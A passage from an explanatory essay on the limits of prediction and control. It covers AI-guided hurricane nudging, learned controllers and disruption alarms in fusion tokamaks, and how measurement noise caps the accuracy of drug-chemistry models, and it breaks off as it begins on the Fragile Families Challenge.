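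Huang, Liu and Lall (2026), in *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, used similar sensitivity to try to prevent disasters. Gizmodo's *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land* reports that in their simulations, which included an AI model called Aurora, changes made a week before Hurricane Sandy's landfall shifted its track by about 320 kilometres and kept it mostly offshore. Other simulated changes raised the lowest temperatures of the 2021 Texas freeze by about 10°C. In idealised models, the nudges used less than 2% of the system's total energy, but even a small percentage of a real weather system's energy could be enormous.

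An AI model can also respond to a nudge in ways that the real atmosphere would not. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) tried to reduce the rain in forecasts of 219 extreme events from 2022, made with Google DeepMind's GenCast. They compared their method with an adversarial attack, which looks for small changes to the input that cause a model to make errors. The attack removed 95% of the forecast rain in the target areas, and in some cases the rain disappeared without falling anywhere else. Their method kept the altered weather closer to patterns the model had learned. It reduced the rain by 31 to 85%, depending on the strength of the nudge, and moved some of it to neighbouring areas.

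When they applied the same nudges in GraphCast, rain decreased clearly in their examples from India and Brazil but only partly in one from Japan. They have not tested the nudges in a physics-based model. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) gives some evidence that such a test could succeed. It reports that the fastest-growing disturbances found with the AI model FuXi also grew strongly in a physics-based model. But Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that AI models tend to miss the rapid growth of the smallest disturbances, so these models may predict the effects of very small nudges poorly.

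### Does sensitivity make control cheap?

Sensitivity clearly reduces the force required, but it magnifies errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere along with the nudge. Suppose a nudge of size u and an error of size δ₀ both grow at the rate λ. After a time T, the effect of the nudge compared with the error in the forecast is

(u · e^(λT)) / (δ₀ · e^(λT)) = u/δ₀

The effect of a nudge and the error in the starting state grow at the same exponential rate, so waiting longer does not improve the ratio between them. If the nudge is a tenth as large as the error, it moves the storm by a tenth of the forecast's uncertainty, whether it grows for a day or a week. Such a nudge slightly changes the odds of a landfall but cannot reliably prevent one.

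A controller can do better by choosing a nudge that grows faster than typical errors, or by measuring and nudging repeatedly. Miyoshi and Sun's controller did both. Each of its nudges is much smaller than the error of a single measurement, but seven nudges of 0.05 can add up to 0.35, slightly more than the error of 0.32 in the estimated state. Control with small nudges therefore depends on accurate measurement and on a model good enough to identify the few useful nudges.

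Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Gizmodo that a weaker nudge has to be made earlier so that it has time to grow, which makes the outcome less predictable. He also noted that the altered Sandy still passed dangerously close to Cape Cod and Nantucket, and he expected lawsuits if a storm steered away from one place destroyed another. Huang replied that a working system would have to keep correcting the storm's path towards the open ocean.

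More computing would help researchers find good nudges, and AI models have already greatly reduced the computation this search needs. But more computing would not supply the energy to carry out the nudges or the measurements to aim them. Researchers also cannot observe what the same storm would have done without a nudge, so they would have to compare the storm with its forecast to judge the effect. If forecasts of a storm's position are typically wrong by 100 kilometres and the nudge moves the storm by 50, a single storm would provide almost no evidence that the nudge had worked. Averaging over four storms, the number Stormfury seeded, would still leave a random error of 50 kilometres. Reducing this to 25 kilometres, half the size of the effect, would take 16 storms, and any systematic error in the forecasts would remain. Huang's team hopes eventually to run such trials on storms far out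 at sea, where a mistake would do the least harm.

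## Fusion plasma: control by fast feedback

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas of charged particles, hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse and release energy. Like the weather, the plasma is turbulent, and nobody can predict its detailed motion. Operators can still keep it in place for seconds or minutes because, unlike the weather, it sits inside a machine that can measure it and push it back thousands of times a second.

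One set of coils creates a magnetic field that runs around the ring. An electric current through the plasma, often hundreds of thousands of amperes, twists the field lines into spirals, which keeps the charged particles from drifting out. Other coils run around the ring alongside the plasma and set its position and shape.

The turbulence comes mainly from the steep drop in temperature between the middle of the plasma and its edge. This drop drives small eddies that carry heat outwards, much as a pan of water churns when heated from below. According to SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun*, advanced simulations can take days or months to predict the plasma's behaviour, while an experiment may last only minutes.

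### Why a tall plasma drifts

Engineers stretch the plasma vertically because a tall cross-section holds heat better. Coils above and below the plasma stretch it by carrying current in the same direction as the plasma does, since parallel currents attract. The two pulls cancel exactly midway between the coils. If the plasma rises, the upper coil pulls harder and the lower one more weakly, so the displacement grows exponentially. The metal walls slow this growth because the moving plasma induces currents in them, which push the plasma back until electrical resistance makes the currents fade. The drift then takes milliseconds instead of microseconds, which leaves time to correct it.

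*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on a machine run by the Chinese company ENN. The control system estimates the height of the plasma from sensor readings, compares it with the target and sets the voltage of a coil that pushes the plasma up or down. The standard controller uses the three-term rule described earlier and needs no model of the plasma. It usually holds the height to within millimetres when the plasma leans against a solid surface, but a plasma held clear of the wall often keeps oscillating by about 5 centimetres.

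The controller can ignore the eddies because the vertical drift moves the plasma as a whole. Xing and colleagues' full model treats the plasma as a rigid body and has 386 variables. They reduced it to two, the plasma's height and vertical speed, to design a second controller. On the real machine, this controller held the plasma for 600 milliseconds with a typical deviation of 6 millimetres. In a simulation of a different discharge (one run of the machine) from the one it was designed for, it left the plasma permanently off target. Adding a term for the accumulated error removed most of this offset, so feedback made up for a fault in the model.

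### How much measurement control requires

As with the bead in the stirred dish, control depends on a steady supply of new measurements. Control theorists have worked out the exact minimum, in a result called the data-rate theorem. Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues (2016), in *The value of timing information in event-triggered control*, give a proof for a system whose displacement x grows at a rate g when nobody corrects it:

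dx/dt = g·x + control

Suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval of width w. Without new measurements, the interval widens to w · e^(gt) after t seconds. A push moves the whole interval but cannot narrow it, because it shifts every possible position equally. One bit of measurement, such as the answer to "is the plasma in the upper half of the interval?", can at best halve the width. With R bits per second, the width after t seconds is therefore at least

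w · e^(gt) / 2^(Rt)

This stays within bounds only if 2^R is at least e^g. Taking logarithms gives

R ≥ g / ln 2

If g is 100 per second, for example, the displacement doubles every 6.9 milliseconds. The controller needs one bit in that time, or about 144 bits per second, equivalent to 18 characters of plain text each second. More computation cannot lower this rate. If several independent motions are unstable, the formula uses the sum of their growth rates, as Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues (2017) show in *Time-triggering versus event-triggering control over communication channels*. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) shows that the formula also applies to a nonlinear system such as a plasma when the aim is to keep it near a point of balance.

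Real machines collect far more data than this. The system in Zhou, Liu and colleagues' *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (2026) records each signal 200,000 times a second at 16 bits per reading, or 3.2 million bits per second. But the theorem assumes a perfect sensor, an actuator of unlimited strength and no outside disturbances, and tokamaks meet none of these conditions.

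Delay lets an error grow before the correction arrives. At g = 100, an error of 1 millimetre grows to 1.1 millimetres after 1 millisecond, 2.7 millimetres after 10 milliseconds and 15 centimetres after 50 milliseconds. Delay can also raise the required data rate. If a sensor sends a message every millisecond but each takes up to 3 milliseconds to arrive, messages queue up and, by the 2017 paper's formula, the minimum rate triples to about 433 bits per second in the worst case.

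A sensor can sometimes send fewer bits than the theorem's minimum if it transmits only when the error reaches an agreed size. The controller can then infer the size of the error from the timing of the transmission, and needs only one bit for its direction. In the 2016 paper, this advantage disappears once the delay reaches ln 2 / g, or 6.9 milliseconds in the example.

Noise reduces the useful information in each reading. Averaging many readings takes time, and the plasma keeps drifting meanwhile.

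A weak actuator sets a limit that better measurement cannot remove. In a simplified case, suppose the coil can push the plasma back at a speed of at most U. At a displacement x the plasma drifts away at a speed of gx, so the coil can recover it only while gx is less than U. If the push comes after a delay τ, the displacement has grown by a factor of e^(gτ) in the meantime, and the largest displacement that the coil can still correct is

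x_max = (U/g) · e^(−gτ)

If U is 5 metres per second and g is 100 per second, the limit is 5 centimetres with no delay, 1.8 centimetres with a delay of 10 milliseconds and 0.7 centimetres with a delay of 20 milliseconds.

### Learned controllers

Conventional systems first reconstruct the plasma's shape from magnetic readings and then use separate controllers for its position, current and shape. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind and the Swiss university EPFL replaced these with a single neural network on EPFL's TCV tokamak. The network took in raw magnetic readings and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The researchers trained it in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score for the results. On the real machine, it produced several different plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas at once. *Reconstruction-free magnetic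 control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the same approach to DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego nearly twice the size of TCV.

In 2024, a team led by Princeton researchers used neural networks on the DIII-D tokamak to avoid tearing instabilities, which break and rejoin magnetic field lines and let heat escape. One network estimated the risk of an instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead. Another adjusted the heating power and the plasma's shape to keep the risk low while maintaining high pressure.

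Princeton researchers have since built a common framework for such controllers, called PACMAN. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) describes five experiments with it, including one with a new tearing controller. When the estimated probability of an instability rises above 10%, the controller redirects one microwave beam to the layer of plasma where the instability would form. Above 20%, it redirects a second. *Sztuczna inteligencja przejęła kontrolę nad plazmą. Ludzkość może spać spokojnie* (Kowal, 2026) reports that in one experiment the system detected signs of an instability about 200 milliseconds in advance and changed the plasma in time to prevent it, though one case does not establish how often this works.

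The tearing model runs in 0.6 milliseconds, but moving the mirrors that aim the beams takes about 100 milliseconds to affect the plasma, so a computer ten times faster would save only about half a millisecond. The whole PACMAN loop typically takes 20 milliseconds, while a human operator needs seconds. Rothstein and colleagues still consider the loop too slow for vertical drift, which can end in a disruption in under a millisecond.

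Xing and colleagues trained a network specifically to control vertical drift. It takes the plasma's height as input and outputs a voltage between −180 and 180 volts, and training rewarded it for reducing the displacement. They used it on EXL-50U in more than ten discharges. In seven of these, they compared 100 milliseconds under the network with the preceding 100 milliseconds under the standard controller. Both typically kept the plasma within 1 to 5 millimetres of the target, but the network used less voltage in all seven. The plasma may have changed between the two periods, so the comparison is imperfect. The network controlled the plasma less well when the plasma current was falling, a condition that differed from its training.

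Learned controllers may also help engineers plan discharges. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained a network to guide a simulated plasma through start-up on EAST, another Chinese tokamak. In 1,024 tests with different targets, it moved the plasma clear of the wall 86% of the time and kept it there until the end 58% of the time. With the highest target currents, these figures fell to 59% and 28%. Adishchev and colleagues believe the machine may be unable to reach the failed targets without extra heating, in which case better software would not help.

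### When feedback comes too late

In a disruption, the plasma suddenly loses its confinement. According to Zhou and colleagues, its heat typically escapes in about a millisecond, and its current then decays over a few to several hundred milliseconds. The heat and magnetic forces can damage the machine. Xing and colleagues examined 251 discharges on EXL-50U and found that 95 ended in a disruption. Vertical drift caused 77% of these disruptions.

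With enough warning, operators can steer away from a disruption or shut the plasma down gently. With less warning, they can inject a large amount of gas, which makes the plasma radiate its heat in all directions instead of concentrating it on a few parts of the wall. This ends the discharge but reduces the damage. The gas valve on EXL-50U opens within 0.5 milliseconds. In a test, the plasma started to lose its heat about 5 milliseconds after the trigger, and its current began to collapse at about 13 milliseconds.

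Zhou and colleagues therefore counted a warning as successful only if it came at least 15 milliseconds before the disruption. Their network reads eight signals every millisecond, and the whole system almost always responds in under a millisecond. In 160 discharges, it gave timely warning of 42 of the 51 disruptions (82%) and raised false alarms in 18 of the 109 discharges that did not disrupt (17%). The false alarm rate was only 7% in an earlier test that mixed discharges from different periods, which makes the test discharges more like the training ones. A network in use has to deal with conditions that have changed since its training.

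Disruptions are harder to predict further in advance. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (Koshizuka and Yaguchi, 2026) tested several prediction methods on past discharges from three tokamaks, scoring each on how well it ranked discharges that would disrupt above those that would not. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of discharges that disrupt, which is 0.15 to 0.31 in these databases. With 40 milliseconds' warning, the best scores were 0.98 on EAST, 0.82 on DIII-D and 0.72 on Alcator C-Mod. With 300 milliseconds' warning, the paper's main method scored 0.50 or less on all three.

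A model that ranks risk well can still produce a poor alarm, because someone has to choose the level of risk that triggers it. Koshizuka and Yaguchi trained the same network for DIII-D three times from different random starting points. The alarms scored 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed disruptions and false alarms. They suspect that their measurements, which describe the plasma as a whole, capture only some of the warning signs on DIII-D and C-Mod. If so, more detailed sensors might help more than a larger network. But on C-Mod the signs may also develop only shortly before the disruption, so even better sensors would have little to detect earlier.

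### Trading speed, prediction and force

Critics of Heninger's pinball argument have cited tokamaks as evidence that the speed of an action, its strength and the quality of prediction can compensate for one another. A fast controller can manage with poor forecasts and weak pushes, while a slow one needs better forecasts or more force.

The formula for x_max shows how much more force is needed to make up for a delay. In the example, every extra 6.9 milliseconds of delay requires a coil twice as strong. A delay of 69 milliseconds would require about a thousand times the force, so a stronger coil can make up for only short delays. Acting quickly allows small pushes to work, as with the nudges that hold a chaotic system on a repeating path. Prediction can make up for slow equipment, as when 200 milliseconds' warning gives the mirrors on DIII-D time to move. Xing and colleagues also mention that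 engineers on EAST use a model to compensate for delay, which lets them control plasmas that drift faster. Such a model cannot anticipate a disturbance that begins after the last measurement.

The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied a similar trade-off in long-term planning. In their model, described in *Valuing Predictability* (2017) and later published as *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021), a decision-maker adapts to changing conditions and pays a cost for each adjustment. The accuracy of forecasts can vary with how far ahead they look. They found that short-range accuracy is often more valuable than long-range accuracy, even when adjustments are expensive and the distant future is very uncertain, because the decision-maker can wait for better forecasts and adjust again.

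A simple calculation illustrates why. Suppose a planner's yearly loss is the square of the gap between the current policy and the ideal one, plus c times the square of any change made that year. Future losses count as much as present ones. The best policy then gives the forecast for s years ahead a weight proportional to μˢ, where μ is the solution below 1 of

c(1 − μ)² = μ

If c is 1, μ is 0.38, and the forecast for five years ahead gets less than 1% of the weight of this year's forecast. If the penalty for change is ten times as large, μ is 0.73 and the share rises to 21%. Long-range forecasts matter more when changing course is harder, and most when there is only one chance to act. The American Economic Association's summary of this research gives the example of farmers, who cannot change their crops a couple of months after planting.

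A stronger coil also cannot make up for sensors that are too slow, because the controller cannot determine which way to push until it has a reading. One of EXL-50U's instruments measures the plasma's temperature every 20 milliseconds, and most of the plasma's heat could escape between two readings. Even with perfect measurements and forecasts, an actuator that is too weak cannot recover a plasma that has drifted beyond U/g.

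A disruption leaves no plasma to correct, so operators have to act beforehand or avoid the conditions that lead to one. Avoidance can work well without precise forecasts. Xing and colleagues cite a survey of JET, a large European tokamak, where better operating methods reduced the share of discharges that disrupted from about 15% to below 4%.

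## Drug chemistry: models trained on measurements that disagree

Drug chemists may have only one or two measurements of a compound, so a bad one does more harm than it would to a tokamak's controller, which receives a new reading every fraction of a millisecond. Each measurement can take days, and laboratories often get different values for the same compound. Models that predict a compound's properties from its structure could save much of this work. But developers have to train and test them on these inconsistent measurements, which makes it hard to tell how accurate a model is and whether it can still improve.

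Potency and solubility are two of the properties that chemists most want to predict. Potency is how little of a compound it takes to affect its target, usually a protein. A common measure is the IC50, the concentration that halves the target's activity. Solubility is the highest concentration of a compound that a solvent can hold at equilibrium at a given temperature. A potent drug is of little use if hardly any of it dissolves in the body. Chemists express both quantities as base-10 logarithms, so a difference of 1 log unit is a factor of ten and 0.3 is a factor of about two.

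### The same compound in different assays

An assay is a laboratory test of a compound. ChEMBL, a large public database, contains more than 85,000 assays that measured IC50, but only 54 of them cover more than 500 compounds. Machine learning needs more data than most single assays provide, so developers often pool all the assays of a target. Landrum and Riniker (2024), in *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, estimated how much noise this adds by finding compounds that two assays had tested against the same target. They expected experimental error to produce differences of about 0.3 log units, but almost 65% of the pairs of values differed by more than that, and 27% differed by more than one log unit.

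Some of this disagreement arises because the assays measure different things. If a compound blocks an enzyme by competing with the substance the enzyme normally acts on, its substrate, then the IC50 depends on the substrate's concentration, [S]:

IC50 = Ki · (1 + [S]/Km)

Here Ki measures how tightly the compound binds, and Km is a constant for that enzyme and substrate. A laboratory that sets [S] equal to Km will find an IC50 of twice Ki, while one that sets it to nine times Km will find ten times Ki. The two results differ by a factor of five, or 0.7 log units, even if both laboratories measure perfectly.

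Laboratories also use different cells, temperatures and variants of the target protein, and people make mistakes when they copy values into the database. *Comparability of Mixed IC50 Data* (Kalliokoski, Kramer and colleagues, 2013) examined ten pairs of values that differed by 3.2 log units and found errors, such as wrong units, in all ten. Of ten pairs that differed by 1.1 log units, only one was clearly wrong and two were doubtful.

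Landrum and Riniker then compared only assays whose database entries matched in almost every respect, including the organism, tissue and cell type. They applied the same test to Ki values, which should be easier to combine because they don't depend on the substrate's concentration.

| Values compared | Differ by more than 0.3 | Differ by more than 1 | Compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC50, all assays | 64% | 27% | 38,022 |
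| IC50, strict matching | 48% | 13% | 340 |
| Ki, all assays | 67% | 30% | 7,734 |
| Ki, strict matching | 69% | 32% | 2,434 |
| Ki, strict matching, suspect assays removed | 58% | 25% | 115 |

Strict matching halved the share of large disagreements in IC50, but it discarded almost 99% of the data. It did not help with Ki. Much of the disagreement in Ki came from 32 assays of a single enzyme. These assays all had the same corresponding author, but their results were sometimes inconsistent, and the original papers gave too little information to explain why. Even without these and other overlapping assays, a quarter of the Ki pairs differed by more than a factor of ten.

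A difference between two measurements contains the errors of both, so it overstates the error of either one. If each has an independent random error with variance σ², their difference has variance 2σ², so the typical difference is √2 times the typical error. Kalliokoski and colleagues corrected for this and estimated a standard deviation of 0.68 log units for a single public IC50 value, which is a factor of almost five.

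### Five laboratories with one protocol

Laboratories can get different results even when they try to do the same experiment. In *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (Niepel, Hafner and colleagues, 2019), five research centres measured the effect of eight cancer drugs on one line of human breast cells. All five received identical cells, drugs and growth supplements, and a detailed protocol. Their first estimates of the drugs' potency still differed by up to 200-fold.

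Genetic differences between batches of cells had little effect, although the researchers had expected them to be important. The way centres counted cells mattered more. One centre estimated the number of living cells from the amount of ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, instead of counting them under a microscope. For the drug neratinib, the maximum effects measured by the two methods differed by only 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. For palbociclib they differed by 0.57, because drugs that change a cell's size or metabolism also change how much ATP it contains. A pilot study with neratinib alone would have made the methods look interchangeable. At another centre, the image software counted some dead cells as living.

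Cells also grew unevenly across the plastic plates. If a technician always puts the highest dose near the edge, poor growth there will look like an effect of the drug. A robot can put the doses in random positions, which turns this systematic error into a random one that averaging can reduce.

After the researchers found these causes, the centres repeated the measurements. The standard error was now within about 2.5-fold for 90% of the potency values, compared with about 1.5-fold for a newly trained technician at a single centre. One centre still used the ATP method, which was the largest identifiable source of the remaining error. Niepel and colleagues estimate that making a large study reproducible adds about 20% to its cost.

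Measurements can disagree even when labs use the same protocol. *Assessment of pharmacogenomic agreement* discusses two sites that tested two drugs on the same panel of cell lines with identical protocols. The correlations between the two sites' results were only 0.57 and 0.39.

### The best score a perfect model could get

The noise floor, the lowest error a perfect model could score against noisy measurements, sets a ceiling on R². This is the usual measure of fit, and it compares a model's squared errors with the variance of the measured values:

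R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the measured values)

A perfect model's mean squared error is the variance of the noise. No model can be expected to do better on new data with independent noise, which gives the ceiling

R² ≤ 1 − σ²_noise / σ²_observed

Li, Zrimec and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise*, derived this ceiling and applied it to the temperature at which an enzyme works best. In their data on 5,343 enzymes, the measured temperatures had a standard deviation of 16.32°C. Repeated measurements of the same enzymes suggested a noise of 7.84°C. The ceiling is therefore

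1 − 7.84² / 16.32² = 1 − 61.5 / 266.3 ≈ 0.77

The best model scored 0.42, so it had plenty of room to improve. The ceiling is an average, so a model may score slightly above it by luck on a particular test set.

Repeating the measurements would raise the ceiling. Averaging four independent measurements of each enzyme would reduce the noise variance from 61.5 to 15.4. The variance of the true temperatures would stay at 266.3 − 61.5 = 204.8, so the total variance would be 220.2 and the ceiling would be 1 − 15.4/220.2, or 0.93.

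A perfect model would also predict a measurement better than a second measurement could. Two sets of measurements both contain noise, so using one to predict the other gives a mean squared error of twice the noise variance. For the enzymes, this gives an R² of 0.54. Earlier researchers had proposed this lower figure as the limit for any model, but some models in Li and colleagues' simulations exceeded it.

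The ceiling depends only on noise in the values the model predicts, so we can't tell from it whether the inputs contain enough information for a model to reach it. Predicting people's lives involves the same difficulty.

### Errors in the inputs

Noise in a model's inputs distorts what it learns. Suppose a property y depends on a quantity x with slope β, but the chemist only has a noisy reading w = x + u, where the error u is unrelated to x and y. The slope of a line fitted to w is the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of w. The error adds nothing to the covariance, which remains β · Var(x), but it does add to the variance. The fitted slope is therefore

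b = β · Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(u))

The fraction is less than 1, so noisy inputs pull the slope towards zero.

For example, Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *DISSOLVR*, quote an old rule for solubility in water, S:

log S = 0.5 − log P − 0.01 · (melting point in °C − 25)

Log P measures how strongly a compound prefers an oily solvent to water. Among compounds with the same melting point, the slope of log solubility (log S) against log P is −1. Suppose the true values of log P have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the readings have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.75. True differences between compounds then account for 2.25/(2.25 + 0.56), or 0.8, of the variance in the readings, and a chemist who fits the slope to these data will get about −0.8.

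More compounds would only give a more precise estimate of −0.8. This slope is still the best for predicting solubility from new readings with the same amount of error, but it underestimates the effect of changing a molecule. Lowering the true log P by one unit should make the compound ten times more soluble, but the fitted line predicts only about six times. Averaging four readings of log P for each compound would bring the slope to −0.94.

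### A model's score and its true accuracy

A noisy test set also makes a model look worse than it is. If the noise is independent of the model's own errors, their squares add:

(error in the test)² = (model's own error)² + (noise in the test data)²

These are root-mean-square errors, the square root of the average squared error. The table shows the effect of noise of 0.6 log units.

| Model's own error | Error in the test |
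|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.60 |

When a model's own error falls by two-thirds, from 0.3 to 0.1, its test result improves by less than a tenth, which nobody would notice on a small test set. Sorkun, Koelman and Er (2020) therefore distinguish between a model's actual and observed performance in *Pushing the limits of solubility prediction via quality-oriented data selection*.

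The noise floor therefore limits a model's score, but the model can still be more accurate than the measurements it learned from, because their random errors largely cancel when it fits a trend through hundreds of compounds.

Vermeire and Green (2020), in *Transfer learning for solvation free energies*, predicted the energy change when a molecule moves from a gas into a solvent, with an average error of 0.21 kilocalories per mole. When they scored their models on a more accurate subset of the measurements, the error was 0.09. Easier molecules in that subset could explain some of the improvement, but noise in the full test set probably hid much of the models' accuracy.

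Systematic errors don't cancel in this way. If n measurements have independent random errors of size s and share a systematic error B, the typical error of their average is

√(s²/n + B²)

With s = 0.3 and B = 0.4, a single measurement has a typical error of 0.5, and the average of a hundred measurements still has a typical error of 0.40.

Errors in solubility measurements are usually systematic, according to *Data-driven organic solubility prediction at the limit of aleatoric uncertainty* (Attia, Burns and colleagues, 2025). A chemist whose solid is impure, or isn't in its most stable crystal form, will get the wrong solubility however often they repeat the measurement. Averaging results from several laboratories helps only if the laboratories make different errors. The paper also cites a study in which 12 laboratories used standardised materials and methods, and differences in data analysis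 alone produced standard deviations as high as 0.74 log units.

If the training and test data share a systematic error, a model can learn the error and still score well on the test. Comparing laboratories would not reveal the error either, because they would all agree on the wrong value.

### Has solubility prediction reached the noise floor?

In 2025, Attia and colleagues concluded that their solubility models were approaching the noise floor. They trained two neural networks of different designs on BigSolDB, a database of published solubilities in many solvents, and tested them on compounds absent from the training data. Both networks had an error of 0.83 log units on one test set, and their errors on another were 0.95 and 0.99. To estimate the noise floor, they found 34 solutions that different laboratories had measured at the same temperature, and calculated a root-mean-square error of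 0.75 between laboratories.

They had two further reasons to blame the test data. On the first test set, both networks stopped improving after training on about 500 experiments, each a series of measurements at different temperatures. The networks' predictions correlated at 0.81 with each other but only at about 0.65 with the measurements. Both findings are compatible with noisy test data, but they would also be expected if both networks had learned from the same compounds and missed the same chemistry.

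The estimated floor of 0.75 log units is also too high for this comparison. It includes the errors of two laboratories, but a perfect model's predictions would differ from the measurements only by one laboratory's error. If the laboratories are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the floor is 0.75/√2, or about 0.53. A model that scores 0.83 then contributes an error of about 0.64 log units, more than a factor of four. The estimate is uncertain because the 34 solutions contain only 8 different compounds.

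*DISSOLVR* (Ramani and colleagues, 2026) made a similar claim for a model built from decision trees. It took the floor to be 0.6 to 0.8 log units, a range from earlier research, and the model's errors were between 0.63 and 0.90 on five of six test sets. The paper acknowledged that this floor is an upper bound on the true noise. The model's error of 0.90 on the Second Solubility Challenge also counts against the claim, because that test includes a set of 100 compounds whose solubility measurements laboratories can reproduce to within about 0.17 log units.

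Members of the same group soon argued that models' errors were still far above the floor. In *SC3*, Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from a later version of BigSolDB, with 101,535 measurements of 1,327 compounds in 206 solvents. They found 481 pairs of compound and solvent that more than one independent source had measured, and fitted a smooth curve to each source's results to compare them at the same temperatures. The sources differed by 0.106 log units on average. They then tested 31 models on compounds absent from the training data. The best had an error of 0.561, which they describe as about five times the floor.

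That ratio compares two different statistics. The 0.106 is an average absolute difference, while the 0.561 is a root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses. The root-mean-square difference between sources was 0.182, so the model's error was about three times as large. The researchers had also excluded sources that disagreed strongly with others, which lowers the measured disagreement almost by definition. With those sources included, the figure rises to 0.356.

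| Work | Basis of the noise estimate | Noise estimate | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attia and colleagues | 34 solutions | 0.75 | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Ramani and colleagues, *DISSOLVR* | earlier research | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.63 to 0.90 |
| Ramani and colleagues, *SC3* | 481 combinations | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| The same, with unreliable sources | 511 combinations | 0.36 | 0.56 |

Copied data could also make the floor look too low, because a value copied from another paper matches the original exactly. The researchers treated two sources as one if their curves differed by less than 0.01 log units. Doubling this threshold would have raised the average difference from 0.105 to 0.127, too little to change the conclusion. Even if the noise were 0.356, the best model's own error would be about 0.43 log units, or a factor of 2.7. The claim that a gap remains is therefore much better supported than the claims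 that it has been closed.

### Error curves and the amount of data

To find out whether more data would close the gap, the *SC3* researchers trained four models on between 5% and 100% of the training data and fitted a curve to the errors:

error(N) = a · N^(−b) + c

N is the number of measurements. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the error levels off at c. When a decision-tree model called LightGBM is tested on new combinations of compound and solvent, the fitted error falls from 0.64 with about 3,000 measurements to 0.49 with 61,000. It would level off at 0.48 with unlimited data, above the estimated floor of 0.15 for this test. When the model is tested on unfamiliar solvents, the error levels off at 0.60 and the floor is 0.03.

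These separate floors may be too low, because at least half of the repeated measurements behind them agree to within about 0.01 log units, the threshold the researchers used elsewhere to identify copies. But the curves level off above both of the *SC3* noise estimates in the table, 0.18 and 0.36. The fits for entirely new compounds, which would be the most useful, are too flat to give a meaningful value of c.

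Ramani and colleagues conclude that the problem is how models represent molecules, not the amount of data, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The training set has about 54 measurements per compound, many taken at different temperatures. If the researchers drew measurements at random within each solvent, even the 5% sample would include most of the 1,144 compounds. In that case, the curves show that more measurements of the same compounds add little, but they don't show how much a thousand new compounds would add.

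### What computation, data and experiments could each gain

Larger models have not closed the gap in solubility so far. ChemFM, which has 3 billion parameters, had the lowest error of the 31 models (0.44) on new combinations of mostly familiar compounds and solvents. On new compounds its error was 0.71, well above that of LightGBM, a far smaller model.

Computation can help more by supplying physics that the measurements leave out. *SC3* first trained a network on about a million solvation energies calculated from quantum chemistry, then on measured solubilities. With 5% of the solubility data, this network did as well as one that skipped the first step and used 25 to 100%. The benefit shrank as the solubility data grew, and the network was still less accurate than LightGBM on new compounds. Calculated energies also contain model error. Vermeire and Green found that theirs differed from experiments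 by 0.40 kilocalories per mole on average, almost twice the error of their final models.

Solubility also depends on how firmly a compound's molecules hold together in its crystal. Attia and colleagues note that chemists can now calculate this from quantum mechanics, but that it takes too much computing for routine use. Faster computers would help with that calculation, but they would not reveal which crystal form another laboratory had used. For example, the two mirror-image forms of tryptophan should dissolve equally well in ordinary solvents, but their published solubilities typically differ by 0.43 log units. Different crystal forms, mislabelled samples or differences between laboratories could explain this. A model that receives only the molecule's structure cannot reduce such uncertainty.

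Carefully reading the original papers could recover some of the information about potency assays that the databases omit. Landrum and Riniker consider this the best way to decide whether two assays are comparable, but impractical for people when a single target can have 2,020 assays. AI systems could do much of this reading, but they could not recover conditions that the papers never reported, as in the enzyme assays with inconsistent Ki values.

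Adding a new kind of data can improve a model more than adding or cleaning data of the same kind. When Li and colleagues gave their model the temperature at which each enzyme's organism grows best, its R² rose from 0.42 to 0.56, although they had to drop almost half of the enzymes. Removing doubtful measurements then raised it only to 0.61. In their simulations, removing the noisiest data helped when the model had most of the relevant inputs, but not when it had only two out of ten.

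Better measurements are most valuable in the test set, which can be much smaller than the training set. Even a far more intelligent chemist would have to wait for them, because no calculation on existing data can reveal an error that all the laboratories share. A few hundred new compounds would be enough to show how far models' errors are above the floor set by measurement error, if several laboratories measured each compound from the same batch of crystals and checked that the crystal form had not changed.

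## Life outcomes: predicting what happens to individual children

When a prediction about a child's life fails, it is hard to tell whether the cause was a poor model, missing information or chance, because each child grows up only once, whereas several laboratories can measure the same compound. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition that is the best-known attempt to find out how good such predictions can be.

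### The Fragile Families Challenge

The data came from a long-running study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000, many of them with unmarried parents. Researchers collected information at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They interviewed mothers and fathers, and later teachers and the children, and they visited homes to test the children's vocabulary and reading. By the time the children were 9, the researchers had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

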